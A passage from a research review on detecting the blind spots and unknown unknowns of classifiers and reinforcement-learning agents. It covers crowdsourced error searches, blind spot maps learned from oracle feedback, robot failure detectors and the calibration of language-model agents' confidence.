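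A query on a correctly classified case, which is wasted in the bandit search, can therefore still produce an error.

A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next. For each rule, it tracks how often the cases are already errors, how often rewritten cases fool the classifier, and how often workers give up. It scores a discovery as 1 minus the cost of the worker's action. It selects rules by Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each rule from the range that fits its results so far, then picks the rule with the highest expected utility. A rule with two successes in three tries has the same average as one with 60 in 90 but a much wider range, so it sometimes gets a very high draw and is picked again.

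Vandenhof and Law ran the method with Mechanical Turk workers on film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text messages that might be spam. To create enough errors, they removed a cluster of similar texts from each training set. The method collected 67.5% more utility than the 2017 bandit search on the film reviews, 32.1% more on the food reviews and 68.5% more on the text messages. Cases from the pool and cases rewritten by workers each made up a substantial share of the discoveries.

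They also tested the method with one part removed at a time. Results were much worse on two of the datasets when workers saw no rule. Removing the rules made little difference on the film reviews, probably because the rules there matched the classifier's confident predictions poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%. Picking rules at random did about as well as picking them with the bandit. So the bandit contributed little to the gain over the older search, which came from the workers and, on two datasets, from the rules.

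The classifier was easy to describe with rules because it was a logistic regression that gives each word a weight, regardless of word order. Rules about which words appear can closely approximate such a model, but they would probably describe a neural network less well.

Errors on rewritten cases may also not matter in practice, because a review that a worker wrote to break a rule may resemble nothing the classifier will ever process. A page that a *Beat the Machine* worker found on the web, by contrast, is real, and an advertisement could appear beside it. Aroyo and Paritosh similarly restricted their contest to unmanipulated photographs because real examples better reveal how a model fails in daily use.

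### When the cases are pictures

Few workers can produce a misleading photograph, though most can write a misleading review. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) argued that asking crowds to invent images is unrealistic and that having them search the web for images is hard to do at scale. They returned to a fixed collection and had people describe its contents.

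In one study, a classifier trained to recognise birds, zebras and trains was also shown photographs of airplanes, giraffes and clocks. It labelled one airplane a bird with confidence 0.999. To find such errors, the method ranks the other test images by their similarity to a given image, once using the classifier's own features and once using the nouns in people's captions. The images most similar to the airplane might be birds against the sky in the first ranking and other airplanes in the second. If the most similar images in the two rankings barely overlap, the prediction is suspect. The method adds the 100 most suspect images to the training set with labels taken from the captions, retrains the classifier and repeats this on a new test set.

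Accuracy was 46% at the start because the classifier could not identify three of the six kinds of object, and it reached 82% by the tenth round. The classifier also became less confident in its remaining errors, so many unknown unknowns had become known unknowns. At first, wrong answers on the missing classes had an average confidence of 0.785, compared with 0.678 for wrong answers on the known classes. By the ninth round, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

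The method found more unknown unknowns among the images it selected than the bandit or Bansal and Weld's coverage method did. But until about 500 images had been added to the training set, the coverage method's images improved the classifier more, because they were spread more evenly over the missing classes.

The comparison favors the new method because it counts only the selected images. To pick 100 images, the method uses five captions for each of the roughly 1,000 test images, whereas the bandit queries only the cases it picks. Once an image has the caption "an airplane in flight", hardly any search is needed to see that the label "bird" is wrong. The captions came from an existing dataset, MS COCO, in which five people had described each photograph, so no live crowd took part.

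### From one error to a group

If errors cluster, a worker who can describe what a group of errors has in common is more useful than one who finds a single error. *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) built on *Beat the Machine* by asking people for patterns among the unknown unknowns. A second classifier is trained on these patterns to find more cases that fit them. Han and colleagues doubt that this works for complicated photographs, where a pattern is harder to put into words.

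In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues collect end users' descriptions of how or why a model failed. Developers use these reports to look for systematic errors.

*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) splits the work of describing an error into two tasks for crowd workers. In one example, an image classifier labelled a kitchen a conference room. In the first task, workers mark the objects that identify the scene, such as the oven, the sink and the counter. In the second, they see a map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier and name the objects there, here a chair and the ceiling. Comparing the two answers gives a description such as "kitchen, oven ignored, labelled conference room". The system applies this description to all similar images in the same partition on which the classifier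 was confident, so one annotated image can flag many errors. Drawing the map requires access to the model's internals, which the bandit search does not need.

To check the descriptions, the researchers gave two classifiers known weaknesses, for instance by removing images with ovens from the kitchen photographs used in training. Workers annotated 300 images from each of two datasets. The system's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that were errors) and recall (the share of errors that were flagged), was 31% higher than the bandit search's. For one classifier and dataset, however, the bandit recovered 63% of the false negatives and the system 53%, although Sharifi Noorian and colleagues write that their system was best on every measure. Removing all human work lowered precision by 26% and recall by 10%, so much of the performance came from the automatic grouping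 of images.

How well one annotation represented its group varied widely. In one dataset, the system found all 98 living-room errors tied to a sofa, with no false alarms. In the other, it found about 5% of the 207 conference-room errors tied to "woman at table". Perhaps people are more likely to name a sofa as a sign of a living room than a woman at a table as a sign of a conference room.

### Can people guess at errors nobody has found?

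In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) gave people a more ambitious task. Each participant saw a text that a classifier had got confidently wrong and explained what might have caused the error, a step the researchers call abstraction. Participants then proposed a different cause that might lead to other errors, which the researchers call extrapolation, and wrote new texts with correct labels for both kinds of explanation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same work separately. The team retrained the classifiers on each set of new texts and counted the confident errors that remained.

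In one example, a classifier correctly read a text containing the word "sad" but labelled it positive with confidence 0.94 after a program changed the word to "dejected". The abstraction was that the classifier is sensitive to less common word choices. The extrapolation was that it might also fail on "despairing", which is hardly a new kind of failure.

The experiment had two classifiers, BERT and the larger Llama 2 7B, judge whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and whether a sentence answers a question. Programs that swap words or alter letters produced extra errors. For comparison, the team also retrained the classifiers on errors already found, with corrected labels. The table shows the average drop in confident errors per task, calculated from the error counts that Lippmann and colleagues report.

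| Task | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Corrected errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 43.7% | 27.7% | 6.2% |
| Film reviews | 18.7% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| Question and answer | 2.6% | 18.8% | 9.6% |
| All three | 21.7% | 23.4% | 8.0% |

People and GPT-3.5 Turbo have nearly equal overall averages, but the results differ greatly between tasks. People did far better at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, which resembles something they do every day. On the question-and-answer task, several participants misunderstood what they were supposed to judge, and their texts helped less than correcting old errors did. In one of the four question-and-answer settings, the texts increased the number of confident errors by 5.5%.

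A few human contributions were unusually good. One worker saw that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 Turbo missed. Lippmann and colleagues conclude that people's best contributions are better than the model's, but that the model is more consistent. The model cost $46, compared with $1,072 for 168 participants. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old when the paper appeared, so current models would probably do better.

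These figures are only indirect evidence that people understood the groups. The researchers counted fewer errors after retraining, but in the main experiment they could not check whether a given explanation was right. They did check this in a smaller study with weaknesses they had planted, and the method worked there. The main comparison also did not include the same number of new texts written without any explanation in mind, so some of the gain may come from fresh training data. Attenberg and colleagues warned in 2011 that training a model on too many of its worst mistakes can ruin it, but here accuracy after retraining stayed within one percentage point of the original.

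Language models can also do the search themselves, as in ProbeLLM. A model can write thousands of test questions without getting bored or confused by the instructions, and like a crowd, it can go beyond any fixed pool. But it cannot supply an independent verdict as easily. In Lippmann and colleagues' study, the person or model that wrote each text also labeled it.

### What a crowd needs

All these searches depend on workers being able to submit complete cases. A web address, a text message or a photograph contains everything the classifier uses, so the operator can run it again and get the same result without reproducing any earlier events. Han and colleagues' objection to invented photographs concerns the same requirement, because a worker who cannot produce a complete case has nothing to submit.

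The model also has to respond immediately. The first version of *Beat the Machine* failed largely because workers sometimes waited hours to learn whether they had succeeded. With an instant answer, a worker can try a page, see that the classifier labels it correctly, and try something else, at almost no cost to the operator.

Finally, outsiders must be able to judge whether an answer is right. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute the right answer once it was known, but they still needed trusted judges because some workers claimed errors that did not exist. Aroyo and Paritosh also relied on pictures that people can interpret reliably. When judging an answer takes knowledge that workers lack, as in the question-and-answer task, they will supply wrong labels in good faith. If the judges lack that knowledge too, paying workers to find errors rewards anyone who can make a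 correct answer look wrong.

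## How are a reinforcement-learning agent's blind spots detected?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method, published in 2018 and extended in 2020, detects blind spots using feedback from an oracle that observes the real state. The oracle either judges the agent's actions or performs the task itself. From this feedback, a program learns to estimate the probability that any given observation is a blind spot, including observations the feedback did not cover. The method does not need complete examples of failures, which are harder to provide for an agent than for a classifier. Someone can check a web page that fools a classifier by running the classifier on it again, but an agent's mistake may depend on where the agent was and on something nearby that it could not detect.

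Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the result a blind spot map. The agent keeps the policy it learned in a simulator. In the real world, it acts alone where the map gives a low probability of a blind spot and asks the oracle what to do where the probability is high.

### Five ways to collect feedback

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five kinds of feedback, which differ in how states come up and what the agent finds out at each one.

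| Feedback | How states come up | What the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct verdicts | At random | Whether its own action is acceptable |
| Random states, mismatches | At random | Whether the oracle would act differently |
| Demonstrations, direct verdicts | The oracle performs the task | Whether the oracle acts differently and, in a later review, whether its own action would have been acceptable anyway |
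| Demonstrations, mismatches | The oracle performs the task | Whether the oracle acts differently |
| Corrections | The agent performs the task while the oracle watches | Whether its own action is acceptable, since the oracle interrupts if not |

With all five kinds, the oracle responds to the real state, but the agent can only record the response under its own observation. For example, if the agent can't tell an ambulance from a large white car and keeps driving behind nine such cars and one ambulance, it records nine acceptable verdicts and one unacceptable verdict for the same observation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this problem state representation noise.

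Mismatches add a second problem, action mismatch noise. For example, the oracle might brake gently where the agent would have let the car roll, though both actions are fine. The agent still records a sign of a blind spot because it observes only that the oracle acted differently. If it treated every such sign as a real blind spot, it would ask for help almost everywhere.

### From conflicting feedback to a map

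With direct verdicts, a single unacceptable one settles the matter, while each acceptable one only makes a blind spot less likely.

A single mismatch does not prove that an observation is a blind spot, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine mismatches with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for estimating the error rates of unreliable observers. The algorithm starts with a rough guess about which observations are blind spots. It uses that guess to estimate how often blind spots and safe observations each produce a mismatch, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

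For example, the algorithm might estimate that 20% of observations are blind spots, and that mismatches occur 60% of the time at blind spots and 5% of the time at safe observations. An observation with two mismatches in five demonstrations would then have a 73% chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would label it safe. On random states, the algorithm did much better than a majority vote, which labeled most observations safe. On demonstrations judged by a lenient oracle, it did no better than a majority vote.

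The last stage extends these estimates to observations without feedback. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the agent's features. This only works if blind spots correlate with those features. An agent that cannot recognise an ambulance may still observe a vehicle's size and colour, so the forest could learn that large white vehicles are risky.

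Blind spots are rare, and a classifier trained on few of them tends to label everything safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore repeat the blind spot examples until there are as many of them as safe examples. To correct the resulting distortion, they set aside 30% of the data and use it to choose a threshold at which the forest flags the same share of observations as the aggregation step estimated to be blind spots. If that estimate is too low, the agent will ask for help too rarely, even if the forest ranks the observations well.

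### Two games with a hidden feature

The experiments used two simple video games, each in a training version and a changed version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit, and the agent observes only the positions of the paddle and the fruit. The changed version sometimes drops bad fruit on the right-hand side. The player should avoid this fruit and loses 100 points for standing directly under it. The agent cannot tell bad fruit from good, so it moves toward both.

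In FlappyBird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, and the training version rewards flying high between the pipes. In the changed version, some pipes are copper, and copper pipes close to the ground cause a strong wind. The bird should approach them low, and flying high there loses 100 points. The agent does not observe what a pipe is made of.

In both games, the hidden danger correlates with something the agent can observe: the right half of the screen in Catcher and the height of the pipe in FlappyBird. The random forest depends on this correlation, and the researchers built it into the games, so the results don't show how often it holds elsewhere.

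The oracle was a program, not a person. It had learned the changed game with all its features, so it had an estimate of the long-run value of every action in every state. A strict oracle accepted only the best action. For a lenient one, Ramakrishnan and colleagues calculated how far each action's value fell short of the best action's in the same state, then accepted the actions with the smallest 95% of these shortfalls in Catcher and the smallest 70% in FlappyBird.

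### Random states gave the best maps

The table gives the map's F1 scores for finding blind spots in Catcher among observations that the feedback had not covered.

| Feedback | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct verdicts | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, mismatches | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, direct verdicts | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | 0.477 | 0.274 |
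| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Under the strict oracle, the choice of states mattered far more than the quality of the feedback. Random states gave a nearly perfect map, while both demonstrations and corrections scored below 0.5. Replacing direct verdicts with mismatches changed the score by less than 0.03 in either case.

Demonstrations do badly because a good player moves away from a bad fruit early, so the feedback contains few positions close to one. A strict oracle's corrections have the same weakness, since it interrupts at every departure from the best action and so leads the agent along much the same path. A lenient oracle interrupts only when an action is very dangerous, which lets the agent come closer to the bad fruit and makes its corrections more informative. (Even so, the worst positions get no verdicts, because the oracle steers the agent away first, a gap that the 2020 extension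 tries to fill.)

Under the lenient oracle, mismatches also gave better maps than direct verdicts, although they are the noisier signal. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this result for demonstrations to the small number of unacceptable verdicts, which made the algorithm underestimate how common blind spots are. The false alarms among the mismatches kept its estimate from falling too low.

The score of 0.99 is better read as an upper limit than as a result to expect in practice, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues included random states only for comparison. They call these states unrealistic because a person would not give feedback at randomly chosen moments. Random sampling is possible in a game, which can start from almost any position, but nobody can put a real car beside an ambulance thousands of times to see what it does.

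### Using the map during play

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then let the agent play the changed games with its map. Whenever the map flagged an observation, the agent queried the oracle for the best action and took it. The table gives the reward in FlappyBird and how often the agent queried the oracle.

| Feedback behind the map | Reward, strict oracle | Asked | Reward, lenient oracle | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
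| None, never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, direct verdicts | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, mismatches | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| None, always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

The map based on a lenient oracle's corrections did best. The agent asked 14% of the time, which closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. Its reward was still −125, worse than a single 100-point penalty.

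Demonstrations reviewed by the lenient oracle gave a worse result than never asking. In them, the oracle flew low from the start, while the agent would have flown high. In the review, the oracle accepted the agent's choices at those early positions, because flying high was not yet dangerous there. The map therefore marked them as safe, and the agent flew up without asking. With the unreviewed mismatches, it would have asked, so the extra verdicts, each correct in itself, removed a useful warning. (This explains why the agent rarely asked, but not why its reward was lower than if it had never asked at all.)

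The same thing happened in Catcher. An agent using a map based on mismatches asked for help while still far from the fruit, and the oracle moved it away before it was in danger. After the review, those distant positions counted as safe, so the agent approached the fruit and reached positions that no demonstration had covered.

### Better detection, worse behaviour

The 2018 experiments assumed a demonstrator who always played perfectly and an agent that had fully mastered the simulator. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in Catcher, using demonstrations with mismatches. The weaker demonstrator chose randomly among the acceptable actions, and the weaker agent had limited training time. Each map used 50,000 labels.

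| Demonstrator | Agent's simulator policy | F1 on observations in the feedback | Reward | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.13 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Acceptable | Optimal | 0.63 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.33 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Acceptable | Suboptimal | 0.48 | 17.7 | 9% |

The two maps with the best detection scores had the two lowest rewards. With a fully trained agent, switching from an optimal to a merely acceptable demonstrator raised the F1 score from 0.13 to 0.63 and lowered the reward from 44.9 to −9.7.

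Detection improved because the acceptable demonstrator's feedback was easier to sort. An optimal demonstrator and a fully trained agent always agree on the left side of the screen, where the changed game is the same as the training game. On the right, they sometimes differ even where the agent's action is acceptable. Some safe observations therefore had no mismatches while others had some, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm grouped the latter with the blind spots. A demonstrator who picks any acceptable action sometimes differs from the agent on both sides, so the safe observations look alike and the blind spots stand out by their higher rate of mismatches.

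The reward fell because the algorithm underestimated the share of blind spots. This raised the threshold, so the agent asked only about half as often. More labels made this worse because they increased the algorithm's confidence in an estimate that was too low.

A blind-spot detector with a higher F1 score can be more dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 observations are blind spots. One detector flags 40 observations, all correctly, for an F1 score of 0.57. Another flags 700, including all 100 blind spots, for an F1 score of 0.25. An agent using the first detector rarely asks for help and runs into 60 blind spots unaided, while an agent using the second asks far more often and runs into none unaided.

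The acceptable demonstrator's data produced the better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.96 for telling blind spots from safe observations, compared with 0.6 for the optimal demonstrator's data. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues supplied the true share of blind spots, the agent with the better ranking also earned much more reward. Nobody knows this share in practice, so they also tried estimating it from optimal demonstrations, which supplied a third of the labels, and ranking the observations using acceptable demonstrations, which supplied the rest. This did much better than using acceptable demonstrations alone.

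Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that relaxing both assumptions improved their models' performance. The table supports this for detection but not for reward, which fell from 44.9 to 17.7, though the agent also asked only about a third as often. They also claim that relaxing both assumptions beat relaxing either one alone, but this holds only for the aggregation step, which sorted 94.4% of observations correctly. The higher reward of the undertrained agent with an optimal demonstrator should also count for less, because an undertrained agent in Catcher is worse at getting under bad fruit and so loses fewer points even if it never asks.

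Reward alone is no better a measure, because the agent loses no points for asking questions. A fair evaluation of a blind-spot map must penalize both questions and mistakes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave this to future work, and note that their classifier weights an unnecessary question and a missed blind spot equally.

Such a calculation would also require knowing how often the dangerous state behind an observation occurs, but the map estimates only whether the observation is a blind spot. If one large white vehicle in ten thousand is an ambulance, an agent with a perfect map would ask 10,000 times for each ambulance. Whether so many questions are worthwhile depends on how burdensome a question is compared with the harm of a mistake.

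### How far a simulated oracle resembles a person

The simulated oracle knew the true state, answered at once and never made a mistake. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect people to give fewer and noisier labels and to correct the agent late, so it would have to work out which earlier action they objected to. At one label per second, a person would need almost 14 hours to provide the 50,000 labels used for each map in the 2020 comparison, for a game whose state the agent represents with three numbers.

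People also have blind spots, and *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human is faultless. Its method uses a small number of human demonstrations to identify features that the person relies on and the agent lacks. It then uses mismatches to train blind spot models, which determine when the agent and the person should hand control to each other.

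Simulated oracles remain common. *CueLearner* (2025), a method for training agents with feedback on their actions, uses programs as oracles because human labelling would be impractical for so many experiments. It uses real people only in a final test with a physical robot. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) also uses simulated experts in its benchmark for agents that must decide when to hand over control. This setting is harder than that of the blind spot map because the agent has no contact with the expert during training and so cannot collect verdicts in advance.

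Researchers can check whether a simulated oracle resembles a person. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of how coding agents learn from corrections, compared its simulated user with records of five AI researchers at work. The records covered 790 moments, and the researcher had corrected the agent in 357 of them. In those 357, the simulated user's feedback matched the preference behind the researcher's correction about 67% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had no human records for such a comparison, so nobody knows how their maps would perform if a person gave the verdicts.

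Another AI agent can now do part of the oracle's job for a physical robot. In *EqC* (2026), a robot learned to fold garments from 18 demonstrations, and an alarm stopped it when an internal measure suggested trouble. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had studied the demonstrations and practised on the robot, then finished the task. The recording of its recovery became a new training demonstration. This was a proof of concept on one task. The agent stepped in only after an alarm, so it would not have caught a mistake that didn't trigger one.

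### What became of the bandit search

Kamar and Horvitz worked on both the 2017 bandit search and the blind spot map. Both methods rely on an oracle with a limited budget and assume that errors share features. But Lakkaraju and colleagues' search needs features that can describe each kind of error, while the agent by definition lacks the decisive feature and must rely on others that correlate with it. The random forest partly fills the role of the partitions, since it uses one error to predict others among similar cases.

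The blind spot method has no bandit and does not adapt what it shows the oracle to what it has already found. When a bandit search finds an error in a partition, it becomes more likely to query that partition again. In the blind spot method, the type of feedback determines in advance how states come up, and finding a blind spot does not change which state the oracle judges next. The bandit search also aims to find as many errors as possible within its budget, whereas the blind spot method uses its budget to train a model that will predict errors later.

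Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that applying the bandit method to reinforcement learning "is not straightforward" and gave three reasons, which they repeated in 2020. One is that "examples (states) are no longer i.i.d. as in supervised learning", where i.i.d. means independent and identically distributed, like photographs drawn at random from a large collection. An agent's states come from following a policy, either its own or the oracle's, so each state depends on the one before it. In their experiments, detection in Catcher was far better with random states than with states from either policy, which supports this point.

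They also point out that several actions may be acceptable in one state, whereas a photograph has a single correct label. A search over agents could reduce this problem by changing the reward. The bandit receives a reward of 1 if the true label differs from the critical class, and the search could instead give a reward of 1 if the oracle rejects the agent's action. The difficulty remains when the oracle only demonstrates actions, because the agent's action may then differ from the oracle's without being wrong.

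Their remaining reason is that some mistakes are catastrophic, so a search should prioritize rare and dangerous blind spots. The 2017 bandit gives the same reward for every error, but the blind spot map also treats all blind spots alike, so abandoning the bandit did not solve this problem. A reward that grows with the harm done would be easy to define, but it would help little with disasters so rare that the search never finds one, because a bandit learns only from the rewards it has received.

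In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested active learning as a way to reduce the number of labels. They said the main difficulty is that the agent would have to query a whole trajectory rather than a single case. It would need to predict which states a run is likely to pass through and choose the run it expects to learn the most from.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) restores much of what the 2018 work left out. A robot learns from a person to avoid harmful side effects. It groups states into clusters, weights each cluster by the number of side effects found there, and uses these weights to sample the states it asks about next. It updates the weights after each round, so its discoveries change where it looks next, as in the bandit search. The robot also chooses which form of feedback to request, based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort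 the feedback takes, and how likely the person is to give it. But the method samples individual states, so it does not solve the problem of choosing whole trajectories.

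## Can confidence and observed features still narrow the search for an agent?

Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the pool of cases in two ways before consulting a human. They drop every case on which the classifier reported low confidence, and they group the rest by their features so that finding one error helps locate others. Neither step can be applied to an agent unchanged, because a policy returns an action without a confidence score, and an agent's observations may lack the feature that separates a safe state from a dangerous one.

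### Three stand-ins for a confidence score

The simplest substitute for a classifier's confidence is the probability that a policy gives to its action. Many policies sample actions from learned probabilities, and one that gives "keep driving" a probability of 0.98 looks confident. This probability reflects how strongly training favoured the action. If the simulator had no ambulances, driving on behind a large white vehicle was always fine during training, so the probability stays at 0.98 behind a real ambulance.

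Some agents estimate the long-run value of each action, and the gap between the two highest values could also serve as a measure of confidence. Suppose that in the simulator, continuing to drive behind a large white vehicle has a value of 10 and pulling over has a value of 4, a gap of 6. Near a real ambulance, the values are −50 and 8, but the agent still computes a gap of 6 because its observation is the same.

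Real experience would substantially narrow the gap only if ambulances were common. If one large white vehicle in ten is an ambulance, driving on is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average and pulling over is worth 4.4, so the two are nearly tied. If only one in a hundred is an ambulance, the averages are 9.4 and 4.04, and the agent looks almost as sure as before. A small gap does not reliably indicate danger either, since two equally good routes have a gap of zero.

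Another option is to train several copies of the policy from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The copies tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and to differ on inputs unlike any they trained on. If an ambulance produces the same observation as a white car, the copies agree, because that observation is familiar from training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues raised this objection in 2020 against uncertainty estimates in general, including those of a robot that slows down where it is unsure of avoiding a collision. They also rejected novelty detection, because it needs the features that distinguish new cases from familiar ones.

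These scores can rank observations, but not the states that produce the same observation. They therefore help a search only if blind spots tend to fall on observations where the agent is unsure or has had little training.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

*SAFE* (2025) tested several such scores on vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It ran three policies on simulated tasks, held out some of the tasks, and measured how well each score separated failed runs from successful ones. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC in each group of scores, with each score averaged over the policies to which it applies.

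| Score | Tasks used for training the detectors | Tasks held back |
|---|---|---|
| Probability or entropy of the policy's action codes | 0.48 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| Disagreement among ten actions sampled from one policy | 0.60 to 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| Likeness of internal features to past successes and failures | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Small network trained on internal features | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.78 |

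Action probability, the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence, was little better than guessing. Disagreement among sampled actions did better, and for one policy it beat the trained network on held-out tasks. But sampling ten actions made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, which is a problem for a robot that has to react in real time.

*SAFE*'s own method is a small network that reads the policy's internal features at each step and scores how likely the run is to fail. It learns from whole runs labeled as failed or successful. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from the scores of past successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 10%, triggers a false alarm. This guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, and it does not cover how many failures the alarm will catch.

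The main drawback for a search is that the network needs failures to learn from. The physical robot experiments used 30 failed and 30 successful runs on each of 13 tasks, or 390 known failures. The failures were also visible on camera, such as when the arm missed a grasp and carried on as if it held the object. *SAFE* reports that the alarm could sometimes come before the failure, but in two examples from the physical robot it came only after the object had slipped or the policy had frozen.

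Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained their detector only on successful runs and treated unfamiliar observations as a sign of failure. Their most reliable score comes from a network that turns familiar observations into values resembling random noise around zero, while unfamiliar ones end up far from zero. They report an average balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a physical robot. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, but an operator would have to pick one in advance.

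Unfamiliarity was a poor sign of failure when conditions changed. In one test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most scores got worse at detecting failure, and some flagged almost every run, including successful ones. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been fair. Still, a detector of this type can flag a green towel and miss an ambulance that looks like an ordinary white car.

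Neither study tested disagreement among separately trained policies. Xu and colleagues left it out because it takes too much computation and because a method they included had outperformed it in earlier work. Neither study hid a feature from the policy, so we can only reason about how these scores would behave at a blind spot like the ambulance one.

### Stated confidence over a long task

Agents built on language models can state their confidence at every step. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, gave five open-weight models 646 questions that called for web research or expert knowledge. Each model tried every question eight times and stated a confidence between 0 and 100 at each step. At the last step, stated confidence separated failed from successful runs well (average AUROC 0.85). Halfway through a run, no confidence measure averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through,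 none had reached 0.70. Measures based on token probabilities, which show how much probability the model gave each piece of text it wrote, did worse than stated confidence.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal from confidence to the agent's changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent stated 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% confidence during its first four searches, which it later dropped, then 85% when it opened the right man's page. Before the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

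A search over finished runs could therefore use final confidence to choose which runs to check. But this ranks whole runs, so it does not show which step went wrong. It also ranks high-confidence failures, the agent's nearest equivalent of unknown unknowns, among the successes.

Accurate confidence at each step would not solve this problem, because it does not guarantee accurate confidence about the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a counterexample. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per run, gets 90% of its steps right and reports a confidence of 0.9 each time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. If its errors are independent, 35% of runs are error-free. If the errors all fall in the same tenth of runs, 90% are error-free, and if every run contains exactly one error, none are. The confidence scores are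 identical in all three cases.

Lin and colleagues also measured calibration at checkpoints along real runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the scores from single steps into one score for the run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last score, the average, or the lowest score, on the principle that a run is only as reliable as its least certain step. Li and colleagues tried six such summaries. Using the lowest score so far raised the AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62, and no summary beat the last score at the end of the run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the token probabilities of the whole run, whereas earlier methods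 used only those of the final action. Li and colleagues did not test that method, but their own classifiers, which combined stated confidence with four measures based on token probabilities, never did better than stated confidence alone.

Training may help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent with a reward that is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of completing the task. The paper reports that this turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal in several environments. If the result holds up, Li and colleagues' finding applies only to agents without such training. But the agent learns from outcomes, so if it trains where there are no ambulances, no outcome will lower its confidence when it is behind one. If it does meet ambulances in training, it can learn at most what share of large white vehicles are ambulances.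 That would still be useful, because the blind spot map doesn't estimate this share.

A confidence filter is less useful for finding an agent's blind spots than a classifier's. A search for a classifier's blind spots can ignore low-confidence cases because the operator can send them to a reviewer anyway. The filter works for an agent only if the agent stops or asks for help when its confidence is low. If the agent carries on, the filter discards real blind spots.

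### When the distinguishing feature is missing

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the data contain features that can describe the errors, so their search can form a group that consists entirely of errors, such as a group of white dogs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume only that blind spots correlate with something the agent observes, which is not enough to form such a group. If 63% of the large white vehicles are ambulances, and the agent cannot otherwise tell these vehicles apart, no grouping by its features can produce a group of them that is reliably more than 63% errors.

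In an invented example, a pool of 1,000 white vehicles contains 100 ambulances. The agent drives past every vehicle, which counts as an error at each ambulance. A person can check any vehicle in the pool, though on a real road, reaching a given vehicle would be difficult or expensive. The table shows how much different features help the search.

| Feature used for grouping | Groups | Error rates | Errors expected from 100 queries in the best group |
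|---|---|---|---|
| Size, closely related to vehicle type | 150 large (95 ambulances), 850 small (5) | 63% and 0.6% | 63 |
| Size, loosely related to vehicle type | 500 large (60), 500 small (40) | 12% and 8% | 12 |
| Lane, unrelated to vehicle type | 500 left (50), 500 right (50) | 10% and 10% | 10 |
| A person's note of the vehicle type | 100 ambulances, 900 others | 100% and 0% | 100 |

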